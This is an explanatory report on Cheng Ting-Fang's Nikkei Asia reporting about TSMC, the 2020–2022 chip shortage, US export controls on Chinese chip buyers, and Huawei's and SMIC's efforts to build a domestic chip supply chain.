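# Cheng Ting-Fang's Nikkei Asia reporting on TSMC, chips and US-China export controls

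## Who Cheng Ting-Fang is and how she reports on the chip industry

Cheng Ting-Fang is the chief tech correspondent of Nikkei Asia, the English-language business publication of the Japanese media group Nikkei. She works mainly from Taipei and covers the semiconductor industry and its suppliers. According to her speaker biography from the events company Terrapinn (2026), she has long been interested in China's attempt to build its own chip industry and in how US-China tension affects the companies that make and sell chips. Taiwan produces about 92 percent of the world's most advanced processors, according to Corrado (2022), so working in Taipei puts her near many of the companies that must follow US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

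Cheng often shares a byline with Lauly Li, a Nikkei Asia tech correspondent since March 2018. The National Press Foundation, an American journalism organisation, says Li has an extensive network in Greater China. Cheng won several awards from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) for her coverage in 2018 and 2019, which the foundation says was about China's chip ambitions and the US crackdown on Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment.

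In 2022 Cheng and Li won the Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade. Michael Peel lists the three winning articles in *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize*. In December 2021 the pair went through the components of the iPhone 13 to explain why Apple could not get enough parts. Less than 36 hours after Russia invaded Ukraine, they and Kim Jaewon in Seoul published a warning that chipmakers could lose essential gases. The National Press Foundation noted in its award announcement that Ukraine controlled 70 percent of the world's neon supply. In July 2022 Cheng and Li attacked what they called the "resilience myth", the belief that a country can bring its whole chip supply chain home.

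Nikkei Asia was also a finalist for SOPA's 2022 technology reporting award with "Chips In The Supply Chain". SOPA's *Media Insiders Series* (2022) lists the entry alongside the transcript of a panel on which Cheng spoke. Cheng and Li won the technology prize three years later with a series on China's response to American restrictions (Nikkei Asia, 2025).

### From chip design to server

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend. Several companies are involved in producing one. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm are "fabless", meaning they design chips but own no factories to make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) is by far the most important foundry. Intel is one of the few firms that both design and manufacture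 chips.

The foundry builds the circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by repeatedly printing patterns, etching them and cleaning the surface. Each generation of the technology is called a process node and is labelled in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. The number was originally a physical measurement, but on recent nodes it doesn't match any one feature of the chip. Export rules still use it. Cheng's example on the SOPA panel was a US rule against shipping tools to China for making chips below 14 nm, which covers the 7, 5 and 3 nm generations.

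The next step is packaging. A saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, and in the ordinary method a machine called a wire bonder connects each chip to its package with fine gold or copper wire. The chips are then tested. AI chips need a more elaborate method called advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they work as one processor. Most leading AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which later became a bottleneck of its own. The same package also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data to the processor quickly. TSMC does not make memory chips, so these come from other companies, including Samsung.

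The finished processors go to server assemblers. Tim Culpan's index of Taiwan's AI supply chain, which Ghost Island Media describes, places Quanta and Foxconn at this downstream stage. Data centres then install the servers. People in the field use "compute" to mean the total computing power available to train and run AI models.

Each of these steps depends on other suppliers. Some sell the machines that etch, print, clean and test chips, and others sell wafers, gases and chemicals. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, and it depends on Zeiss of Germany for the mirrors. Nikkei Asia's "resilience myth" article cited a Boston Consulting Group count of at least 50 chokepoints in the chain, meaning items for which one country or region holds 65 percent or more of the supply. The United States leads in design software and in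 at least 23 types of essential equipment.

That concentration gives export controls their reach, and the United States uses two legal instruments to take advantage of it. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. The foreign direct product rule extends export controls to goods that companies abroad make with US technology, so it can cover a chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American tools.

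### What suppliers can see

Cheng explained how she works on the SOPA panel in September 2022, when China's zero-COVID policy was still in force. Before the pandemic, she had travelled to exhibitions and industry fairs in China to meet people and learn what was going on. By 2022 she had to rely on company announcements and on keeping in touch with sources she had built up long before. She called it "extremely difficult" to win over a stranger in China through LinkedIn or similar platforms. She had a better chance if someone she already knew took a job at a Chinese company she covered, though she would lose that source if the person changed jobs again. Even old contacts had grown careful. Some would not discuss sensitive matters on the messaging app WeChat, and some also distrusted Microsoft Teams but did not want to install anything else.

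Cheng got around this by reporting through the supply chain. A single product needs parts from many companies, and suppliers in Taiwan, Japan, Singapore and the United States do a great deal of business with China. A reporter in Taipei who cannot reach the Chinese buyer may well be able to reach the Taiwanese firm that sells to it. Cheng told the panel that reporters should maintain these relationships even when there is no story, and not only turn up to ask for numbers. Her sources also have their own positions to protect. She said no executive in Taiwan wants to break American export rules, though she questioned whether the rules are wise in the long term, and many of these executives run factories in China.

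For the "resilience myth" article, Nikkei Asia interviewed more than two dozen senior executives over five months. Most gave their names when discussing their own company's products, as executives at BASF, Merck and Zeiss did, but mostly stayed anonymous when discussing a customer or a delicate negotiation. An unnamed executive at a Taiwanese supplier to TSMC, for example, described waiting more than a year for an order of 100 valves and tubes and receiving only 10.

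An anonymous supplier knows what a customer ordered, what delivery date the supplier promised, whether it will miss that date, and what the customer asked for afterwards. People familiar with the meetings told Nikkei Asia that TSMC had sent a team to Japan in June 2022 to find out why machines were late, and that Tokyo Electron and Screen Semiconductor Solutions had said they might miss even the extended delivery dates. The same month, Nikkei Asia reported, citing sources, that Samsung had asked suppliers to delay shipments while it reviewed its inventories. In both cases the sources were describing events from their own work, and a reporter can ask a second supplier the same question.

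Suppliers find it much harder to see a buyer's reasons. During the shortage, some PC makers placed bigger and earlier orders than they needed, to keep capacity away from their rivals. To a supplier, such an order just looks like strong demand. A valve maker also doesn't know what officials in Washington or Beijing intend, or how the market is doing beyond its own customers. A company that is late with its own deliveries has an incentive to blame its suppliers, so it makes sense to check such accounts against company statements and industry figures, as the coverage of the chip shortage allows.

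### Following the shortage upstream, 2020 to 2022

The chip shortage first drew public attention when it hit carmakers. Nikkei Asia's *Asia's chip crunch slams the brakes on carmakers' COVID recovery*, from early 2021, traced its causes. Car sales collapsed in the first months of the pandemic, and TSMC's automotive customers were still cutting orders between July and September 2020. When demand suddenly returned in the fourth quarter, buyers of chips for 5G phones, laptops and game consoles had already claimed much of the capacity. Even a simple power-management chip took about 50 days to make, plus a week or two for packaging and testing, and car-grade chips could take longer. Many of the missing parts were also made on older process nodes, in which the industry had barely invested for years.

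An analyst at the research firm IHS Markit told Nikkei Asia that the chip shortage would be over by the second half of 2021. But the third quarter of that year was the worst for carmakers, with 3.5 million vehicles lost, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023).

By April 2021 the shortage was affecting Apple and Samsung too. *How the chip shortage got so bad*, a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, attributed the shortage partly to the US-China conflict. Huawei had stockpiled all the chips it could before US restrictions took effect, and other Chinese companies did the same for fear of being next. Huawei's competitors raised their own orders in the hope of taking its customers. When Washington blacklisted SMIC, China's largest foundry, SMIC's clients placed backup orders at other foundries that were already full. Mark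 Liu, then TSMC's chairman, acknowledged that customers were almost certainly double-booking. Cheng and Li discussed the stockpiling again in their iPhone article that December and traced the origins of Apple's trouble to before COVID-19.

The obvious remedy was to add capacity, but in April 2021 Nikkei Asia found that the machines needed to do so were also running late. SemiMedia's *Lead time of semiconductor manufacturing equipment is being extended* (2021) summarises the figures. Wire bonders from Kulicke & Soffa of Singapore took 10 to 12 months to arrive. Wafer saws took five to eight months, up from the usual one to three. Mitsubishi Electric was quoting more than a year for some of the laser drills that chip-substrate makers use, and customers were ordering 50 or even 100 at a time.

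Part of the reason was that the machine makers could not get chips. *The global chip shortage has created a shortage of...chipmaking machines*, by Sharma, quotes a Nikkei Asia passage in which one person with direct knowledge says so. Chipmakers respond to a shortage by ordering machines, but the machines contain microcontrollers, small control chips that typically come from the same older process nodes the carmakers were competing for. Without microcontrollers, the machines ship late and new production lines start late, which keeps microcontrollers scarce and delays the next batch of machines.

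Amkor's *Automotive Chip Shortages*, written from the packaging side of the industry, confirms the loop for wire bonders. It points out the irony that a microcontroller shortage was delaying Kulicke & Soffa's machines when many of those microcontrollers had probably gone through a Kulicke & Soffa machine. The company's finance chief put the wait at almost 40 weeks, a little below Nikkei Asia's range. Lockdowns also lengthened the wait by leaving some equipment makers short of workers, and orders for 100 machines at once would have stretched delivery times in any year.

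A year later, on 7 April 2022, Nikkei Asia reported that waits for vital equipment had lengthened to 18 months. The cause was now a shortage of parts. Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and ASML were short of lenses, valves, pumps, engineering plastics and electronic modules, according to Taiwan News's account of the report. This time TSMC and ASML quickly confirmed the problem on the record. Within a week TSMC's chief executive spoke of "unexpected" constraints on tools, and a week after that ASML said it could fill only 60 percent of key orders. The market researcher TrendForce put lead times at 18 to 30 months, according to Evertiq's *Material shortages impede semiconductor equipment lead time*.

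In the "resilience myth" article that July, Cheng and Li looked further up the supply chain. The valves and tubes must not contaminate the chemicals that run through them, so their makers use special plastics called fluoropolymers. Only Chemours of the United States and Daikin of Japan supply one of these, PFA. Fluoropolymers come from the mineral fluorspar, and China accounts for nearly 60 percent of its production. Government subsidies for chip factories do not address these dependencies.

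The shortage ended because customers stopped buying. In late March 2022, TSMC's chairman said demand for phones and PCs was starting to slow. Three weeks later ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Nikkei Asia: "We see no signs of any weakening in our customer base. Zero." They could both be right, because chipmakers order machines for factories that will open years later, so a slump in phone sales affects a machine maker's orders late. By July chipmakers were warning of excess inventory, which Gordon (2022), in *Chipmakers warn that the chip boom is over*, partly blamed on manufacturers' frantic stockpiling. In the fourth quarter, the inventory index in Gartner's *Navigating the Dynamics of the Chip Market* (2023) moved into surplus.

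TrendForce had expected the machine delays to disrupt expansion plans most in 2023. By then much of the industry had too many chips, so the loop was never fully tested. Nikkei Asia's sources had partly anticipated the glut. In early 2021 the chairman of the chipmaker Vanguard International warned that record orders could mislead, and in April an industry executive predicted corrections once one of the big buyers began to cut, though nobody could say when that would happen. The delivery dates in the coverage held up well against later company statements, but the forecasts of when supply would meet demand were much less accurate.

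Carmakers waited longest for relief because their chips came from older nodes that had attracted little investment. S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage cut their production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The loop returned in 2026 for makers of chip-testing equipment. DIGITIMES Asia's *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch* reported that they faced severe shortages of processors and other chips for their own machines. This time they were competing with AI data centres for supply.

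## How US rules cut Chinese customers off from TSMC and Nvidia

Huawei began the stockpiling that later worsened the chip shortage because it expected Washington to cut off its suppliers. Washington did so in two stages. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List, which restricted its American suppliers. Chips made in Taiwan were harder to restrict, because US export rules covered a foreign-made product only if it contained more than a set percentage of controlled American content or was the direct product of certain sensitive American technology. TSMC kept making chips for Huawei for another year.

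### How American tools bring a Taiwanese chip under US law

On 15 May 2020 the department closed that gap by amending the foreign direct product rule. The text, which the Federal Register (2020) printed four days later, applies to a foundry when four conditions hold:

1. The factory contains equipment that is essential to making the chip. Testing machines count.
2. That equipment is a direct product of listed US technology or software. A machine from a non-American maker can meet this condition too.
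3. The chip comes from a design or other technology that Huawei or one of its listed affiliates developed.
4. The foundry knows that the chip is going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

The foundry then needs a US licence before it ships the chip, even if the chip never enters the United States. Under a separate clause, chip design files also fall under US control if Huawei creates them with American design software.

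TSMC could have escaped the US rules only by removing American technology from its factories. In July 2020 an analyst asked whether TSMC could build an advanced production line without any such technology within five or ten years. Chief executive C.C. Wei replied that the industry moves to a new generation every two years and that TSMC needs the best equipment to keep up. He said that doing without American tools would be "extremely difficult" and that TSMC was not trying to do so.

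Under the rule's grace period, a foundry that had started producing a Huawei chip before 15 May could ship it without a new licence until midnight on 14 September. This covered only wafers already in production, so Huawei couldn't use the four months to place a last round of orders.

### Huawei's stockpiles and the TSMC cutoff

Huawei had started preparing well before the rule. Cheng, Li and Liu (2019) reported in *Huawei stockpiled 12 months of parts ahead of US ban* on 17 May 2019 that the company had told suppliers six months earlier that it wanted a year's supply of crucial components. The headline simplifies the sources' account, in which Huawei held between six months' and more than a year's supply of the parts most exposed to export controls, and at least three months' supply of less important ones. Huawei was also approving more suppliers outside the United States. It now wanted three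 or four suppliers for a component it had once bought from only the top one or two makers in the world.

A year later, on 18 May 2020, Nikkei reported that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei. Citing multiple sources, it said TSMC could still ship chips it had already taken orders for or started making, as long as they shipped before mid-September. TSMC said it did not disclose order details and called the report "purely market rumour", according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip maker TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions*.

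TSMC confirmed both points within two months. In the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), finance chief Wendell Huang says the company had taken no new orders or production starts from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship wafers after 14 September. Caixin Global's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions* (2020) credits the statement to the chairman, Mark Liu. Anyone could have worked out the September date from the rule, but Nikkei needed its sources to learn that TSMC had already turned orders away instead of waiting for a final version of the rule or applying for a licence.

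TSMC lost Huawei, a major customer, but told investors that it still expected revenue to grow by more than 20 percent in dollar terms in 2020, because orders for 5G phones and high-performance computing were filling the freed capacity.

Later in May 2020, Nikkei reported that Huawei had a second stockpile, holding one and a half to two years' supply of Intel server processors and of programmable chips from Xilinx, another American company. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* summarises the story. Huawei had begun buying at the end of 2018, soon after Canada arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou. Huawei disclosed that it had spent 167.4 billion yuan ($23.45 billion) on stocks of chips, components and materials in 2019, 73 percent more than the year before.

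Huawei's chip buying helped to cut its cash flow by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion, according to Barrett (2021) in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*. The company's other results for the year look at first like evidence against reports of that buying. Revenue rose only 3.8 percent, after 19.1 percent the year before, and fell by 11 percent in the last quarter. Ken Hu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, blamed a chip shortage for the trouble in its phone business.

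But the two-year reserve consisted of Intel and Xilinx chips for base stations and cloud servers, which Huawei could buy finished and store. Its flagship phones needed advanced processors, and the May 2020 rule had cut off production of the ones Huawei designed itself. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint estimated in March 2021 that Huawei's chip stockpile would run out by the middle of that year. Huawei phones had also lost much of their appeal abroad after Google withdrew its Android services in 2019. The results are therefore consistent with a large stockpile that helped some of Huawei's businesses for longer than others, but they don't show whether the server chips lasted two years.

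### From one customer to whole classes of chip

The 2020 rule had a weakness in its fourth condition. The rule applied only if the foundry knew that a chip was going to Huawei, so another customer could order chips in its own name and pass them on.

In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip. A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC had discovered on 11 October that chips for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to that customer and informed the US and Taiwanese authorities, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Taiwan's economic ministry said the customer was an old one whose contract predated the 2020 deadline. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, and Huawei said it had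 not made any chips through TSMC since the rule changed. Both statements could be literally true if a third company had placed the order. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added 16 companies to the Entity List, including the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which was allegedly involved in Huawei's access to the chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

By then the US was restricting more than individually named buyers, having required a licence since October 2022 to send anyone in China a chip above a set performance threshold. In November 2024, at the US government's request, TSMC stopped shipping AI chips made at 7 nm or below to customers in China, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC stops shipping powerful GPU chips to China* (2025).

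A foundry can't easily tell whether a chip exceeds a performance threshold, because it did not design the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control office, explains the problem. A customer can lie about what the chip does. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and the file doesn't always reveal the chip's performance. The existing warning sign was a package with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance threshold. A customer could also order a modest-looking chip and have another company package it into something more powerful.

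The rule, which companies had to follow from 31 January 2025, therefore starts from facts manufacturers can check. If a foundry makes a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, the rule presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip and requires a licence for it. That presumption can be overcome, but not by an unvetted customer.

| Way to overcome the presumption | Who vouches for the chip | What the rule demands | Open to a Chinese designer? |
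|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | The US government, by vetting the designer | A place on a list that began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek | No |
| Authorised designer | The designer, through the foundry | Headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, no Chinese parent, and details that the foundry reports to Washington every quarter | No |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry | Packaging outside China and Macau, and a statement that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Yes |
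| Packaging by an approved company | The packaging company | The same statement about transistors, from one of 24 companies on the first list | Yes |

The certifier estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the density the process node allows. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, 300 square millimetres of silicon reaches the limit of 30 billion. The limit applies to the whole package, so a designer cannot avoid it by splitting a large processor into several small ones. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the rule as issued raised the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

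Chinese designers could use only the last two routes, which is why the list of packaging companies became known as a "white list". TSMC told many of these designers that it would suspend shipments at 16/14 nm and below unless a listed company packaged the chips, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Jiwei that TechNode summarises. TSMC also required a copy of the packaging company's certificate before shipping, Wang reported in *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms*. The restriction covered much more than AI chips. A Chinese company with an ordinary 16 nm product now had to use an approved packager to prove that the product was ordinary, and might have to move its packaging out of China to do so.

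### Companies that acted before the rules did

By 2025 Chinese buyers had learned from Huawei's experience to order early. After two rounds of US controls, Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with about a tenth of the training power of the H100, its 2022 flagship, and a fifth of the H100's capacity for inference (running a trained model). In *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, which KrASIA republished, Nikkei Asia reported that the three internet companies had asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. In April the Trump administration announced that the H20 would need an export licence, and Nvidia delivered fewer chips than the companies had requested.

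The figure of one million comes from one person briefed on the matter. Another source put the orders at more than $12 billion and said that several billion dollars' worth had shipped in time. That works out to about $12,000 a chip, which is plausible. Nvidia declined to comment, but said on 15 April that it expected the curbs to cost it $5.5 billion in the quarter. That fits a large undelivered order, though it doesn't confirm the number of chips. An executive at a supplier that met ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business after the announcement said they were "very calm" and hadn't changed their plans for new data centres. Chinese companies were also looking for ways to buy Nvidia chips outside China, such as setting up overseas subsidiaries.

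TSMC also prepared for US restrictions that had not yet become law. In August 2025 Nikkei Asia reported, citing sources, that the company would keep Chinese machines out of its new 2 nm production lines. According to Taiwan News, the reason was the Chip EQUIP Act, a bill from Senator Mark Kelly and others. It would stop companies that receive US subsidies or tax credits from buying equipment from "foreign entities of concern", a category that most people expect to include Chinese toolmakers. TSMC had a large stake in the bill because it was building advanced plants in Arizona.

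TSMC had used etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC and equipment from Mattson Technology, an American firm with a Chinese state-backed owner. About a year earlier it had considered removing Chinese tools from its 3 nm lines, but those had been in mass production since 2022, and putting a new machine into a working process can reduce the share of usable chips. Mass production at 2 nm was only just beginning, so a change there carried less risk. TSMC would not name its equipment suppliers and replied about diversification and risk management without confirming or denying the report.

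American controls had so far kept US technology from Chinese buyers, and the bill would also keep Chinese technology out of factories that supply the United States. Meghan Harris, a former US official, told Nikkei Asia that Washington should block Chinese toolmakers from American plants "at a minimum", to help prevent China from producing its own tools.

### The controls in December 2026

US policy on Nvidia's sales to China is looser than it was in 2025. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip is below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth and the exporter meets certain conditions. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and eligible chips first enter the United States, where they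 incur a 25 percent tariff, before going on to China.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing also required import licences, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. The US apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

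In November Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. If the $2.4 billion covered all of those chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a third of the implied price of the weaker H20. Most of the stored chips were therefore probably not counted in that quarter's sales, unless the Reuters figure is too high. Either way, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government was now holding back deliveries.

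The United States has meanwhile tightened access to chips outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This covers the overseas route Chinese companies were exploring in 2025. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

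The same rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, a group that includes every Chinese designer. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers elsewhere until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status, after which an applicant can keep working as an authorised designer for only 180 days.

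TSMC's factory in Nanjing also depends on American permission. In September 2025 the US withdrew the waiver that had let suppliers ship controlled equipment and materials to TSMC in China without individual licences (Hawkins and Lee, 2025, *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*). Taiwan also put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list on 14 June 2025, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025), so a Taiwanese company that wants to supply either of them has to comply with Taiwanese export rules as well as American ones.

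## How Huawei and Chinese chipmakers built replacements

After TSMC stopped making its chips, Huawei needed a Chinese foundry to make them. Such a foundry needed experienced engineers, as well as machines and spare parts that in 2020 came mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan. Nikkei Asia reported on Chinese companies' efforts to get both, and later on their efforts to do without foreign suppliers.

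### Hiring from TSMC

Engineers were easier to get than machines because they could change employers. In August 2020 Nikkei reported that two little-known, government-backed projects had hired more than 100 veteran engineers and managers from TSMC since the previous year. According to *China hires over 100 TSMC engineers in push for chip leadership*, KrASIA's republication of the story, Quanxin (QXIC) in Jinan and Hongxin (HSMC) in Wuhan had each hired more than 50. Former TSMC executives ran both companies. One source said HSMC offered up to two and a half times TSMC's salary and bonuses. The projects aimed to make 14 nm and 12 nm chips, which were two to three generations behind TSMC's but as advanced as any in China.

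TSMC replied that fewer than 5 percent of its staff leave in a year. Sources said it was more worried about its trade secrets. It asked equipment makers to renew a pledge not to sell the Chinese projects any tools customised for TSMC.

The same story contained signs of trouble at HSMC, which planned to spend 128 billion yuan ($18.4 billion). Its investors and the local government had been slow to provide the money, and one investor was a property developer who did not know how chips are made. HSMC collapsed within a year, and the fifty people from TSMC could not do much without a finished factory. KrASIA's *US-China tech war*, from May 2021, points readers to an article about the company's "billion-dollar grift". QXIC did not become a major chipmaker either, and neither company appears in Nikkei Asia's 2026 account of the firms that make advanced chips in China or are preparing to.

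TSMC veterans had more effect at companies that already had production lines. Liang Mong-Song, SMIC's co-chief executive and a former senior research manager at TSMC, helped SMIC spread its most advanced process from Shanghai to its Beijing plants.

### Stockpiling machines, then replacing them

SMIC prepared for American restrictions much as Huawei had. In autumn 2020 Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC was buying more etching, lithography, cleaning and testing machines than it needed that year. It was also stockpiling more than a year's supply of parts that wear out, and had set up a central warehouse with other Chinese chipmakers to share them. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's other co-chief executive, had denied that the company was buying ahead of a US clampdown. But SMIC had raised its planned capital spending for 2020 from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, more than twice its revenue the year before. The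 increase is consistent with Nikkei Asia's report, though new factories would also have raised spending. On 25 September the Commerce Department warned American suppliers that they would need a licence to keep shipping to SMIC.

SMIC was also trying to remove American equipment from one of its 40 nm lines by the end of the year, and hoped to build a 28 nm line without it within three years. TSMC and Intel had introduced 40 nm production about a decade earlier. SMIC could already make small quantities of 14 nm chips with foreign machines. Giving up American tools would have set it back several generations, and the stockpile gave it time to replace them.

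Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of storage chips in Wuhan, took the search for replacements furthest. Cheng and Li (2021), in *US-China tech war*, reported that more than 800 people, including staff from its suppliers, had worked on the project full time for two years. According to the text that KrASIA republished, YMTC traced the origin of everything in its production lines, down to the screws and bearings inside its suppliers' machines. It gave each supplier a score for geopolitical risk, with American parts scoring worst, and sent engineers to check the origins that suppliers reported. Suppliers with risky parts then had to explain how they would find alternatives.

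The audit also showed that YMTC could not replace foreign high-end lenses, precision bearings, vacuum chambers and programmable chips. The company kept building production lines with American equipment while it worked on its "Plan B". CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites Nikkei Asia's report and adds, based on its own industry sources, that YMTC tried to buy directly from American toolmakers' foreign suppliers.

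Cheng and Li's article explains why American pressure helped Chinese toolmakers. Beijing had subsidised the chip industry for years, but Chinese chipmakers preferred the machines that Samsung and Intel used. A manager at one Chinese chipmaker asked why anybody would risk production quality on an untried local tool. The threat of sanctions made chipmakers more willing to take that risk, which gave local toolmakers production lines on which to find and fix their tools' faults. One executive described an unwritten understanding that at least 30 percent of the tools in any new or expanded plant should be Chinese. In 2020 Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, increased its profit by more than 73 percent. But the industry had started from a very low base, and Bernstein Research estimated that China met about 10 percent of its own demand for chipmaking equipment.

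### SMIC's 7 nm chips

In 2022 a consultancy found a 7 nm SMIC chip designed for cryptocurrency computing. At the SOPA panel that September, the moderator asked Cheng about reports that SMIC had begun mass-producing 7 nm chips. She said SMIC would try all kinds of machines rather than just shut its plants, so it could probably make such chips. But she said the quality might still be very low, and she would not call it mass production.

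Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023 with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, which Fortune (2024) called a surprising advance in Huawei's effort to build a domestic supply chain. SMIC made the chip partly with American equipment. A flagship phone needs far more processors than a niche cryptocurrency product, so within a year SMIC had moved beyond the stage Cheng described.

Her doubts about quality stayed valid longer. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it must print the finest layers in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In February 2026 a source told Nikkei Asia that "the key bottleneck is still the quality and quantity of the output", according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

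### Huawei's investments and task forces

Huawei had designed its own chips and paid other companies to make them. After 2019 it began to invest in the companies it would need if it had to rely on China alone. It did so mainly through Hubble, a venture capital arm it had set up in April 2019, a month before the US blacklisted it. In January 2021 Nikkei Asia went through Chinese business records and found that Hubble had invested in at least 25 companies, 20 of them in the chip industry. The stakes ranged from 3 to 15 percent, according to KrASIA's republished version of the report. The investments covered design software, materials and production equipment, all fields in which foreign companies led.

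The transcript of the SOPA panel quotes Cheng as saying that Huawei took a stake in "about 5%" of semiconductor companies in 2019 and invested in 32 percent of chip-related companies in 2021, after the crackdown. The percent signs are probably a transcription error, and the figures are numbers of companies. With some 20 holdings at the start of 2021, Huawei cannot have owned part of a third of China's chip industry that year. The figures are also unlikely to be the sizes of its stakes, because 32 percent is more than double the largest stake Nikkei Asia found. Huawei had made seven of its 25 investments before 2020, so five chip companies in 2019 is plausible, and so is 32 by or during 2021. KrASIA's *Huawei's web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains* reports that by late 2025 Huawei had invested in more than 60 chip companies, some of which were buying competitors and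 building new plants.

Huawei needed more than small stakes to secure a place to make chips. Nikkei Asia's cover story *China's chip industry fights to survive* (2022) reported that Huawei was leading a stealthy effort to build a domestic supply chain. One partner was Fujian Jinhua, a memory chipmaker that Washington had already blacklisted. According to Lu's summary of the report in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, Huawei engineers had arrived to help Jinhua restart production and refit its plant to make logic chips for Huawei.

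Most of the chipmaking companies in Huawei's network are owned or backed by local governments and do not have Huawei in their names. DIGITIMES calculated in May 2025 that the network could reach 20 sites if research centres were included. The arrangement spreads the cost, and it makes the Entity List harder to use because Washington must identify each company before listing it.

In April 2024 Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei was building a research centre for chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines, on a new campus in Shanghai. The whole campus would cost about 12 billion yuan ($1.66 billion). KrASIA's *Huawei building vast chip equipment R&D center in Shanghai* says Huawei offered up to twice what local chipmakers paid and had hired engineers with experience at Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and ASML. American rules had made recruitment easier by making it harder for Chinese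 citizens to work for foreign chip companies in China. One engineer said that most recruits could not last through a three-year contract, because Huawei expected them to work around the clock without days off.

### The December 2024 investigation

In December 2024, Cheng, Li and Shunsuke Tabeta reported in Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* that Huawei had hired hundreds of people with experience at companies such as TSMC, Intel, Applied Materials and KLA, and sent them in task forces to its production partners. These engineers sat in on the partners' technical meetings and helped solve production problems. The article looks closely at three partners.

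| Company | What it could do by late 2024 | What it had not yet achieved |
|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor, Jiangyin | Offer a workable alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging | Scale: its peak capacity was about a tenth of TSMC's |
| SiEn, Qingdao | Run test production at 14 nm, with two additional plants built | Mass production at 14 nm, and the 7 nm node it was aiming for |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | Make memory with technology similar to that of Taiwan's Nanya, the fourth-largest maker of DRAM (a computer's working memory) | High-bandwidth memory, which it was only exploring |

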